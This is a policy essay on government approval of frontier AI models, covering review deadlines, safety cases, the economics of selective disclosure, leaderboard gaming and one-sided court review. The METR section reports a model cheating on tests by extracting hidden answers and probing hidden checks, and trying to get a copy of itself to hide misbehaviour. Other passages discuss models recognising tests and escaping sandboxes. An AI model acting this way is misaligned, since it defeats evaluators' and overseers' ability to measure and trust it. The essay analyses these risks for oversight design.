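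These reviews show that a government can test many models before release without relying only on the companies' scores. But officials mainly check what a model tells the public, and they can judge an answer about politics by reading it. Judging whether a model could break out of a test environment is much harder. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so they don't cover internal deployment.

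### Deadlines and default approval

The most consequential clause of the American AI Security Act may be the one that permits deployment if the government fails to finish its review in time. This default protects developers from an agency that is slow, understaffed or unwilling to make a decision it might regret, but it also lets models through when the agency is short of staff. Suppose the NSA can review five models in a 60-day period and developers submit eight. Three would be released without a complete review, whereas under the Sanders and Casar bill their developers would have to wait.

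Default approval also gives a developer a reason to respond slowly. The NSA would probably have questions after reading the file and running its first tests. If the initial 30-day period kept running while the developer prepared its answers, a two-week delay would use up nearly half of it. Without refusing anything, the developer could also send a very large file on the last permitted day and leave officials to search it. US merger law has a remedy for this. Companies generally have to wait 30 days before completing a large merger, but if officials ask for more information, the wait continues until 30 days after the companies supply it.

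Customers might struggle to distinguish a model released because time ran out for its review from one that passed, since both would have gone through an NSA review. An agency could prevent this confusion by publishing which models it had finished reviewing, but attackers might then learn which ones it had not.

Default refusal has its own problems. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would end only when the new department was fully staffed, so a Congress that disliked AI could prolong the pause by withholding money, while one that liked AI would face pressure to declare the department ready too early. As developers' losses grew, officials would also have more reason to approve weak applications.

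Governments have little data on how long a review should last. The draft executive order allowed up to 90 days, and the final version cut this to 30 after industry representatives argued that the longer period would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The change shows what the industry would tolerate, but not how long it takes to test a model properly. A month may be enough to run a prepared set of hacking tests, but it is probably too short for officials to notice that the tests are the wrong ones and design others.

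### Evidence about a model that does not exist yet

If an authority approves only releases, it acts too late to prevent accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. A rule that applied before or during training could cover that stage. But officials cannot test a model before it is trained, so an application made before training has to rely on forecasts, results from earlier models and promised safeguards.

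Developers can forecast some results of training well, including the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. The loss falls fairly smoothly as developers use more computing power. A common formula is L = aC^(−b) + c, where L is the loss, C is the number of operations, and a, b and c are constants that developers estimate from small models. If b is 0.05, using ten times as much computing power cuts the part of the loss above c by about 11 per cent. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) states that the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

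But an official needs to know whether the model will be able to help someone make a pathogen, and that can't be determined from an 11 per cent improvement in predicting text. OpenAI acknowledges in the same report that some abilities remained hard to predict. Even if a forecast is accurate for the planned training, it can miss abilities that the product gains from later training, better tools and longer running times.

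Results from earlier models are good evidence about a new training run that is only slightly larger than the last one, but weaker evidence if the developer has changed its methods. The developer may have invested in the new run because it expects those changes to matter. An official would need to know what had changed, which is among the information developers guard most closely.

The planned safeguards are easier to check than the forecasts, because much of the equipment exists before training starts. An inspector could look at the network, test whether the training computers can reach the internet, and ask who can stop a run overnight. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) describes OpenAI's current safeguards, which include cutting off live internet access, adding several layers of isolation and using its strongest models to attack its own defences. In September,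 one of OpenAI's internal models gained limited internet access through a mistake in the network's configuration, and the company paused some of its training. Even a good written plan would not have revealed that mistake, though a good inspection might have if it had taken place after someone made the mistake and before the model found it.

An authority could reduce its reliance on forecasts by approving a training run in stages. The developer would get permission to use a certain amount of computing power, then stop and test a saved copy of the partly trained model before applying for the next stage. Officials would then compare the developer's forecast with the test results, and a developer whose forecasts were repeatedly wrong would get shorter stages. Each stop costs money because chips stand idle or move to other work. Tests of a partly trained model can also miss abilities that appear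 only after the final rounds of training.

The authority would also have to define a training run. The 2024 bill counted anyone who takes "steps to initiate a training run" of a covered model as a developer, which includes companies that have not yet made anything. This wording is less useful for internal models that engineers retrain almost continuously. Lorica raises a similar question about proposals to pause "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve the process that produces better AI systems. He doubts that anyone could enforce a pause without deciding whether it covers a coding agent that improves the training software, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results.

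Lorica finds it more practical to require an evaluation of each internal model before the company uses it to develop the next one, since officials would at least have a model to test. But he asks who would set the criteria, and doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough. He is also sceptical of proposals to make companies offer a model to the public for three to nine months before using it for internal research. The public has no access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems, so it would not discover what the model might do with them.

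### Safety cases before reinforcement learning

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that a safety case should come before frontier reinforcement-learning runs. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Training agents this way may involve tasks that require writing and running programs, so the model can do harm while it is still in training. It may also learn to get high scores in unintended ways, including by attacking the scoring system. It therefore makes sense to ask for the safety case before the run starts.

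A safety case for such a run might claim that the model cannot leave its isolated environment, that monitoring software would detect an attempt, and that staff could stop the run before it did serious damage. Each claim would need evidence, such as a record of attacks on the environment by people and by earlier models. A reader could ask how strong the attackers were compared with the model the company expects to produce.

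The best-known criticism of safety cases comes from an inquiry into an aircraft accident. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Leaked fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review (2009), found that the safety case had missed the danger and that careful work would have exposed it.

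The review blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years. People therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE Systems left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and more than 30 per cent unclassified, and did not tell its customer, the Ministry of Defence, how many remained. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the result without checking it properly.

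An AI developer would face similar temptations. By the time it writes its safety case, it has reserved the chips, hired the staff and perhaps told investors when to expect the model, so an employee would cost it far more money by concluding that the run is unsafe than by concluding that it is safe. The developer could point to the lack of serious harm from earlier models, much as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying were treated as evidence of safety. That argument would be weaker for AI, because the Nimrod was much the same aircraft in 2006 as in earlier years, whereas a developer starts a new run to get a more capable model.

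Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's safety case failed because people did it badly. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but as shorter documents that the people who operate the equipment would write and use. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for dangers instead of trying to prove safety. Some safety engineers now also require the writer to list "defeaters", facts that would make a claim false, and to answer each one. For the claim that a model cannot leave its test environment, the list should include a configuration error. Defenders can add that a written argument leaves a record of who claimed what, which helped the review work out what had gone wrong.

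This reply is persuasive if someone outside the project has the time, skill and authority to reject the argument. A list of defeaters is limited by its author's imagination and candour, and QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod case shows that appointing an independent adviser does not guarantee an independent check. A safety case for training is also harder to check than one for an aircraft, because inspectors cannot examine a model's abilities before it is trained, whereas they could have seen how close the Nimrod's hot pipe was to the fuel. The most useful parts of the case will therefore be those about the building, the network and the people.

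### The case against licensing

The most common objection is delay, which affects safety as well as profit. Banks and hospitals can use an advanced model to find weaknesses in their own software before criminals do, so delaying the model also delays this defensive use. The executive order partly avoids this problem by arranging early access for selected partners. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, considers short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise. An open-ended pause has much greater drawbacks, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Their worry is reasonable, because a pause in one country would not stop developers elsewhere. The Sanders and Casar bill would have the government pursue such agreements, but the pause would start without them.

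Licensing also tends to favour established companies. A large developer can spread the cost of lawyers and safety staff over many models, while a new one must pay for them before it has any revenue. Training approvals increase this advantage, because an established company can submit results from its earlier models and a newcomer has none. A computing threshold protects small companies that stay well below it, but does little for one trying to compete with the leaders, the kind of company that competition policy is most meant to encourage.

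The Congressional Research Service warns that reviews also enlarge the government archives that thieves might target. Participating companies might face probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of attempts to break its safeguards. An approving authority ought to ask these questions, but a leak of the answers would harm companies that had answered honestly.

The hardest objection to answer is that approval can give false assurance. Lorica warns that private testing firms could repeat the failure of the rating agencies before the financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that assessed their securities and many shaky mortgage-backed securities received top grades. A government department would not have the same motive, but it could also give false assurance if it lacked experts, and Lorica expects agencies to struggle to hire people who understand these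 systems. Investors who relied on the grades did less checking of their own, and customers, insurers and foreign governments might likewise check an approved model less carefully.

Approval also covers only what the authority looked for. A model could pass the NSA's review for cyberattacks and weapons and still give dangerous medical advice. The authority could reduce the risk of misunderstanding by stating what it tested for, which version it tested and for how long, but developers would have little reason to repeat those limits in their advertising.

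Casar replies that companies in no other industry set the rules according to their own tolerance for risk. One alternative to licensing is the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. An audit can find a fault in a model already in use, but a licence can keep the model from being used until somebody has checked it, which matters most for irreversible harms.

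## How a file of true documents can mislead

In both a records demand and an application for approval, officials read a file that the developer put together. Even a file of accurate documents can mislead them if the developer leaves out others that would change their conclusion. This selective disclosure is harder to punish than a lie because no sentence in the file is false.

Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly in the context of sellers and investors. Their best-known result is that, under certain conditions, a company gains nothing by hiding bad news, because others infer it from the company's silence. Those conditions describe what a regulator must know before it can treat a gap in a file as evidence.

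### Why silence can give a developer away

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considered a salesman who knows how good a product is and can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. Sanford Grossman published a similar analysis the same year. Both concluded that buyers end up learning everything the salesman knows. Economists call this "unravelling" because staying silent stops working in stages.

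Suppose every AI developer runs the same safety test, which gives a score from 0 (very dangerous) to 100 (very safe), and scores are spread evenly over the range. A developer can show its score or withhold it, but cannot falsify it. The regulator knows every developer has a score, and it treats any developer that withholds its score as having the average of all the withheld scores.

If every developer stayed silent, the regulator would credit each of them with 50. Any developer that scored above 50 would therefore disclose its score. The remaining silent developers would have scores between 0 and 50, so the regulator would credit them with 25. Those with scores between 25 and 50 would then disclose too, lowering the average of the rest to 12.5, and to 6.25 after another round. This continues until the only silent developer left is one that scored 0 and has nothing to gain either way. The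 regulator can therefore correctly infer that a silent developer has the worst possible score.

No law compelled anyone to disclose in this story. But the story holds only if disclosure costs nothing and the regulator knows that a score exists, can check it, and is suspicious enough to draw the right conclusion from silence.

Each of these assumptions is doubtful for frontier AI. Developers have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, so a regulator can't assume that withheld information is damaging. The regulator can also rarely check a score without the developer's help.

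Unravelling is often incomplete even for much simpler products. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that makers of good food products used voluntary nutrition labels but makers of bad ones often did not, and that the unflattering facts became visible only when labels were mandatory. Food makers all know roughly what is in their food, and shoppers know this, but a regulator cannot assume that an AI developer knows its product as well.

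### When nobody outside knows whether a test took place

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, the accounting theorist Ronald Dye (1985) sought to explain why managers withhold forecasts that would cost them nothing to release. In his model, a manager may have no information, and readers can't tell whether that is the case. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for one with no news.

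The safety-score example shows how much this protects. Let p be the probability that a developer never ran the test, and write scores as fractions from 0 to 1. A developer with a score hides it if it is below some threshold t. The silent group then contains developers with no result, whose models would average 1/2, and developers hiding a score, whose models average t/2. At the threshold, showing the score and hiding it must be equally attractive, so the average of the silent group has to equal t:

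[p × 1/2 + (1 − p) × t × t/2] / [p + (1 − p) × t] = t

The solution is t = √p / (1 + √p).

| Chance that a developer has no result | Scores it pays to hide (out of 100) | Share of silent developers who are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Below 9 | 90% |
| 10% | Below 24 | 68% |
| 25% | Below 33 | 50% |
| 50% | Below 41 | 29% |

A very small doubt about whether a developer has a score to disclose is enough to stop the unravelling. If only one developer in a hundred has skipped the test, all those with scores below 9 can stay silent and hide among the few that have no score. Their models are the ones the regulator most needs to know about. The regulator will strongly suspect that a silent developer is hiding a low score, and it will be right nine times out of ten, but it cannot tell which silent developers skipped the test.

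When a developer reports no test score, the regulator may not know whether it has none or is hiding a bad one. This uncertainty does more damage under a records demand than under prior approval. A regulator that must approve a model and wants a score of 80 can refuse every developer that doesn't report a score, which is hard on those that have no result but stops those that are hiding a bad one. A regulator that must find grounds to intervene may be unable to act just because a developer is probably hiding something.

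For AI developers, p, the chance that a developer has no recorded result, is probably higher than 1%, and they have some control over it. A developer can decide not to run a test whose result it fears, or have engineers try the test informally and keep no record. Either choice makes "we have no data on that" easier to believe. A regulator can lower p by requiring every developer to run a specific test. A developer that then submits no score has either broken the rule or hidden the result.

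A mandatory test leaves another gap. The manager in Dye's model has one piece of news or none, while a developer has thousands of results. An official may know that the company ran cybersecurity tests but not whether it ran them twenty times or two thousand, and so cannot tell how many results are missing.

### Readers who are not suspicious enough

Unravelling also depends on the reader. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows that a decision-maker can learn the truth from a single informant with a stake in the decision if the decision-maker thinks strategically, knows which facts are relevant and knows what the informant wants. Such a reader asks about each relevant fact and assumes the worst about any that the informant leaves out.

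An AI regulator can easily meet the last of these conditions, because a company that applies to release a model wants to release it. Knowing which facts are relevant is much harder. An official who has never heard of a type of failure won't notice that the file contains no test for it.

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition among informants is not generally enough to expose what each conceals when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. It helps more when the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed. Two AI developers compete for customers, but neither has the other's logs, and both would lose if the regulator learned that a test they both rely on is worthless. Someone whose systems an AI agent has broken into has more clearly opposed interests. The authority could also create opposed interests by appointing someone to argue against approval, as some courts do.

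In laboratory experiments, people are less suspicious than the theory assumes. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment in which one participant played a researcher who could use private information to pick a favourable sample, and another decided whether to approve the result. The researchers behaved much as theory predicted, but the evaluators deviated from it significantly. The paper also reports that the researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample.

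Overly trusting readers also get less information. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* studies companies that decline to forecast their earnings. In its model, if stock prices don't fully reflect what a company's silence implies, the company has less reason to disclose, so fewer companies do. Similarly, a regulator that routinely accepts gaps in applications can expect more of them.

Erlei and colleagues tested how people use incomplete information about AI systems. Participants did three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews, and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems. Some of the systems were "lemons", meaning products whose poor quality a buyer cannot see. Quality covered both a system's accuracy and how good its data was. One group of participants saw neither, another saw only the accuracy, and a third, the benchmark group, saw both.

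Showing participants only the systems' accuracy helped them avoid most of the lemons. The gain was large enough to offset a doubling of the number of lemons, but it shrank when lemons made up most of the market. Even with full information, participants did not make ideal choices. They avoided the lemons but delegated only about 58 per cent of decisions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time, and so lost about a fifth of what they could have earned.

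These participants were users choosing a tool, whereas officials reading an application have more time and training. The experiment is still relevant to regulators because the experimenters made every system show its accuracy, so no seller could substitute another figure when accuracy was poor. The result supports requiring the same figure from every developer, even an incomplete one, but not letting developers pick their own figures.

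### Five clean runs out of twenty

A worked example shows how much depends on who picks the evidence. Suppose a regulator starts with a prior probability of 50 per cent that a model is dangerous. A test gives an alarming result in 30 per cent of runs on a dangerous model and in 5 per cent of runs on a safe one. The developer has run the test 20 times, and the regulator will see five of the runs.

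Bayes' rule tells the regulator how to update. With even prior odds, the probability that the model is dangerous after seeing some evidence is

P(evidence if dangerous) / [P(evidence if dangerous) + P(evidence if safe)]

Now suppose the developer chooses the five runs. A dangerous model produces 14 clean runs out of 20 on average, and the developer needs only five. The model would produce fewer than five about six times in a million. A safe model produces about 19 and practically never falls short. The probability that the developer submits five clean runs is therefore almost exactly 1 in both cases, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 1), or 50 per cent. The regulator knows no more than before, even though all five test logs are genuine.

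If the regulator instead draws the five runs at random, a dangerous model would produce five clean runs with probability 0.7^5 = 0.168 and a safe one with probability 0.95^5 = 0.774. If all five are clean, the probability that the model is dangerous becomes 0.168 / (0.168 + 0.774), or about 18 per cent, even though the documents in the two files could be identical.

The worst outcome occurs when the developer picks the runs and the regulator treats them as a random sample. The regulator will then estimate the risk at 18 per cent when the evidence justifies an estimate of 50 per cent. If its rule is to approve models with a risk below 20 per cent, it will approve one it should refuse.

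Seeing all 20 runs would be better still. If one of them was alarming, the probability of danger would fall to 1.8 per cent. Three alarming runs would put it at about 55 per cent, close to even, and six would raise it to 99.8 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent: once we know whether the model is dangerous, the result of one run does not help predict the next. But real test runs often share prompts, tools and settings. In the extreme case, the five runs amount to one run repeated, and five clean results lower the probability of danger only to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.95), about 42 per cent. The calculation also fails if the model can recognise a test and behaves well whenever it does. A dangerous model would then pass as reliably as a safe one, and a random draw would be no better than the developer's choice.

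Hand-picked evidence can still be informative. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a larger sample with the same number of random results. Which is more informative depends on how the results are distributed. If only a good high-jumper can clear two metres, the best of 20 jumps reveals more than a jump picked at random. Selection does most harm where a bad candidate can easily match the best results of a good one. Safety tests tend to be like this, because even a very dangerous model behaves harmlessly most of the time.

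The reader of a selected sample also has to know how large the original sample was. If the regulator knows that there were exactly 20 runs, unravelling starts to work again. A developer with 19 clean runs would submit all 19, so the regulator would have reason to suspect one that submits only five. If the regulator doesn't know the total, a developer with a dangerous model can simply test more. It would need on average about 27 runs to collect 19 clean ones, and the seven extra runs may cost very little. Some fields make researchers register their tests before running them, and the history of unpublished drug trials shows the need for this.

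### When the applicant decides how long to test

A developer that hid nothing would still have the advantage of deciding when to stop testing. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, analysed this with medicines in mind. In their model, a company pays for research and wants approval whether or not its product is good. The regulator gains if it approves a good product and loses if it approves a bad one. Every result is public as soon as it arrives.

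Let q be the probability that the product is good, G the benefit of approving a good product and B the harm from approving a bad one. If the regulator must decide immediately, approval breaks even when qG = (1 − q)B, or q = B / (G + B). If the harm from a dangerous AI model were nine times the benefit of a safe one, approval would break even at a 90 per cent probability that the model is safe.

A company that can make a single take-it-or-leave-it application will stop its research and apply as soon as the probability reaches 90 per cent, because more testing could only weaken its case. The regulator will approve the application, and the evidence justifies that decision. But on average the regulator gains nothing compared with refusing every application, because at this break-even point the expected benefit equals the expected harm.

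Suppose that half of 100 models are dangerous. If testing is free and delay doesn't matter, the company can keep testing each model until the evidence either puts the chance that it is safe at 90 per cent or proves that it is dangerous. Even if the company reports every result truthfully, the regulator will approve about 56 models, all 50 of the safe ones and about six dangerous ones.

Henry and Ottaviani show that a regulator does better by committing to a standard of evidence before the research starts than by asking for more after each application. If the regulator can keep asking, the company will foresee this and give up sooner when early results disappoint, so some good products never reach approval. The best standard for the regulator is above its break-even point but below what it would demand if it could keep asking. The lower standard encourages the company to continue testing,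 which leaves both sides better off than under open-ended requests.

For AI, this suggests that an authority should announce its standard before the developer starts testing, set it above the point where approval is barely worthwhile, and then resist raising it. The American AI Security Act would do little of this, because it sets a deadline for officials but does not itself specify how much evidence of safety is enough.

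Henry and Ottaviani also give developers an argument against strict standards. They find that when research is expensive enough, or the losses from delay are large enough, society does better if the company keeps the right to make one final application. A strict regulator ignores the company's research costs and profits, so it rejects or discourages too many good products. This conclusion counts the company's gains along with everyone else's, and whether to count them is a political choice. It also depends on the losses from delay being large compared with the harm from a wrong approval. For a model that might cause a catastrophe, that harm is so large that even the break-even standard requires near certainty that the model is safe.

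In the earlier example, a regulator that starts from even odds needs eight randomly drawn runs, all clean, to be 90 per cent sure that a model is safe, and 23 to be 99.9 per cent sure. A developer could supply either number in an afternoon if each run took minutes, but even eight would be a serious expense if each were a week-long simulated attack on a company's network.

These results assume that the regulator sees the research as it happens. Henry and Ottaviani explain in a footnote that the outcome stays the same if the company watches the results in private and discloses them later, provided that the company can prove what it found and the regulator can see how long the research lasted. If the regulator cannot see how long it lasted, the company can start again whenever the results disappoint. A dangerous model gives eight clean runs in a row about 5.8 per cent of the time, so a developer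 that repeated the whole series would need about 17 attempts on average to get one it could submit. An authority that sets a standard of evidence therefore also needs a reliable count of the attempts.

### Twenty-seven private versions of one model

Outsiders have measured something close to this on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. Visitors type in a question, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the votes into a score for each AI model. An AI model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 per cent of comparisons between them. The ranking has greatly influenced the press and the industry, so companies have a strong motive to do well in it.

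*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies tested several private versions of a model under false names and published only the score of the version they chose. Between January and March 2025, Google had 10 private versions on the main ranking. Meta had 27, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate ranking for models that interpret images. The study found no private versions from academic laboratories.

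Publishing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are equally good. Each score depends partly on luck, because different visitors vote and ask different things. The highest of N scores is likely to reflect good luck, so on average it is higher than a single score. To check this on the real ranking, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model made by their employer, Cohere. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other companies' models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

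The paper also contains a simulation, but its figures are inconsistent. In one place it gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena, which runs the ranking, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the gain comes from how much variation the researchers assumed, which they had not taken from real scores. LMArena estimates the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new visitors vote.

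LMArena also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. This is true, and the margins for the two different versions overlap too. But a company that can discard its lower score benefits from chance differences within the margin of error. If the margin is about 20 points either way, as it was here, and errors follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies will on average score about 20 points too high when it is chosen. New votes then reduce the advantage, so LMArena is right that it may not last.

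The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues call private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replies that it published its policy in March 2024, that any provider could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that Cohere had nine models tested before release in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the ranking, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena did agree that when a company has tested more than 10 versions at once, it will label the scores provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in after release.

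LMArena's best point is that a good test should help companies find their best model. This is reasonable for a customer, who wants the best version and doesn't care how many worse ones the company threw away. A safety regulator needs to know about the discarded versions too. If 26 versions of a model behaved alarmingly and one did not, the company has probably found a lucky result or a fragile one, and the 26 failures are the most informative part of the record. New votes correct a lucky score on Chatbot Arena because thousands of strangers keep testing the model for free, but nobody repeats a one-off safety test that a developer ran in private.

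A published score can also come from a different version of a model than the one people use. Singh and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena did not guarantee that the version in the ranking matched the one available to customers. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score may have been accurate for the version tested, but a reader who combined them would have wrongly assumed that a single model achieved them all.

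Sometimes a developer leaves out how it prepared for a test, even though practice on similar questions can greatly raise a score without making the model much better at anything else. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70 per cent lifted the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it gained little on other tasks. LMArena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI system, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on the real ranking.

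FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, raised a similar concern. *The Benchmark Trap* recounts that OpenAI cited its results on these problems when it announced its o3 model in late 2024. OpenAI had paid to have the problems created and had agreed with their maker to keep this quiet until the announcement. OpenAI's promise not to train on them was only verbal. A reader who knew this would have asked more questions about the score, though none of it proves that the score was inflated.

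### One set of tests, three results

The rules for scoring a test can change its result more than the choice of runs. In June 2026, for example, METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

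GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often in tests by METR (2026), which detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it packed code into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check. METR then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

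| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its normal method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, by METR's normal method, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. If the cheating counted as success, GPT-5.6 Sol could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. If a law required approval for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, the same behavior would put the model below the threshold under one scoring rule and above it under the other two.

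Each rule can be defended. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants the task done properly. A security official might prefer to count at least some of the cheating as a sign of ability, because a model that gets round a test's rules may well be more dangerous than its official score suggests. Leaving the cheating out seems neutral, but it cost METR all its data on several of the long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

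METR published all three figures. A developer that had run the same tests privately could have reported only one, with a truthful description of the method. It would have had reason to give the low figure to a regulator and the high one to investors. Changing the scoring rule afterwards also takes less work than repeating the tests. A regulator can guard against this by fixing the rule in advance, or by asking for the logs and the results under every reasonable rule.

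Even a fixed rule depends on the tester finding the cheating. Under METR's normal method, any cheating it missed would have counted as success and raised the score. METR also thinks the prompts and exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so two honest testers could get different cheating rates from the same model.

When the independent measurement failed, METR relied partly on figures from OpenAI. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, citing the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's report, and the company could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. The review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

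METR found the visible misbehaviour partly reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect and report cheating and attempts to conceal it, it would probably also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In one incident OpenAI reported, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A file with no incidents could therefore come from a safe model or from one that had become better at hiding its misbehaviour. METR considers it impossible to tell which from the usual pre-release tests without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

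## One-sided review of surveillance orders and search warrants

Courts have long decided some matters on one party's evidence. When police want to search a house or tap a phone, they apply to a judge who hears only from them. Lawyers call this one-sided review *ex parte*, Latin for "from one party". Nobody tells the suspect, who could otherwise destroy evidence or stop talking. The FBI reasoned similarly in 2016, when it decided not to warn Donald Trump's presidential campaign that Russia might be working with someone in it. A senior official feared that anyone already involved would conceal what they had done.

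Because the court hears only the applicant, the law usually requires a sworn statement, which makes a deliberate lie a crime. It also imposes a duty of candour, which means the applicant must disclose material facts that count against the application, since there is no opposing party to present them as there would be in an ordinary lawsuit. The affected person can usually challenge the decision later.

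The duty of candour is much older than electronic surveillance. In *Dalglish v Jarvie* (1850), an English judge compared someone seeking an urgent injunction to someone buying insurance, who must volunteer whatever the insurer would want to know. The Court of Appeal applied the duty strictly in a 1917 tax case. Princess Edmond de Polignac's application had misled the court about the facts, so the judges refused to consider whether she was right about the tax. An applicant who conceals something can therefore lose an order that an honest applicant would have won.

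### From the agent's file to the judge's order

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which Congress created in 1978, approves surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists. Its eleven federal judges take week-long turns on duty, and the court works almost entirely in secret. *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), describes how an application reaches the judges.

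An FBI agent writes a request setting out the facts that establish probable cause. Probable cause, the standard for most American searches, requires reasonable grounds for a belief but much less than proof. Several layers of FBI supervisors and lawyers must approve the request. A lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division then drafts the application, relying mainly on what the agent supplies.

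The agent also assembles a "Woods File", which must contain a document to support every factual statement in the application. The agent and a supervisor both sign a form to confirm that it does. The FBI introduced this procedure in 2001, after the court had complained of errors in 75 applications.

The court normally receives a draft application at least a week before the government wants a decision. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that one of the court's own lawyers reads the draft, telephones the government with questions and writes an analysis of the application's weaknesses for the judge. The judge may be ready to approve the application, or may want more facts, a shorter order or a hearing. The government can then amend the application, defend it or drop it. A final version needs a certificate from the FBI's director or deputy director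 and the approval of the attorney general or a senior deputy. If the judge finds probable cause that the target is an agent of a foreign power and uses the phone or account in question, the judge can approve an order lasting up to 90 days for an American target, which the government can apply to renew.

At a hearing, the judge can ask many questions, but the only people there to answer them are the Justice Department's lawyer and a witness from the agency that wants the order. The court has no investigators to check the FBI's files. In August 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked an audit of rule-breaking at the NSA, Walton told the Washington Post that the court "is forced to rely upon the accuracy of the information" it receives and could not investigate breaches itself (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2013). The Post reported that the court had five lawyers to review reports of violations.

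The statute requires the judge to decide on the facts the applicant submits. Collyer (2019), then the presiding judge, explained in *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* that this is because the agency has the information and the means to get more. The court therefore holds the government to a "heightened duty of candor". Its review can protect people's rights only if the agency discloses every material fact it knows.

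### What the FBI left out about Carter Page

Collyer wrote that order because the FBI had failed in this duty. Between October 2016 and June 2017, the FBI applied four times to surveil Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser whom it suspected of working with Russia. A different judge approved each application, which let the FBI surveil Page for about 11 months. DOJ OIG's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications, after investigators examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses. Seven were in the first application and all three renewals, and the renewals added ten more.

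Five of the first seven were omissions. For example, the FBI cited Page's past contacts with Russian intelligence officers as grounds for suspicion. It did not mention that another US agency had approved him as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013, or that he had told that agency about some of those same contacts. The Justice Department lawyer who drafted the application had asked about Page's relationship with the agency. The FBI agent replied that it was "dated" and "outside scope", although the FBI had a document showing otherwise.

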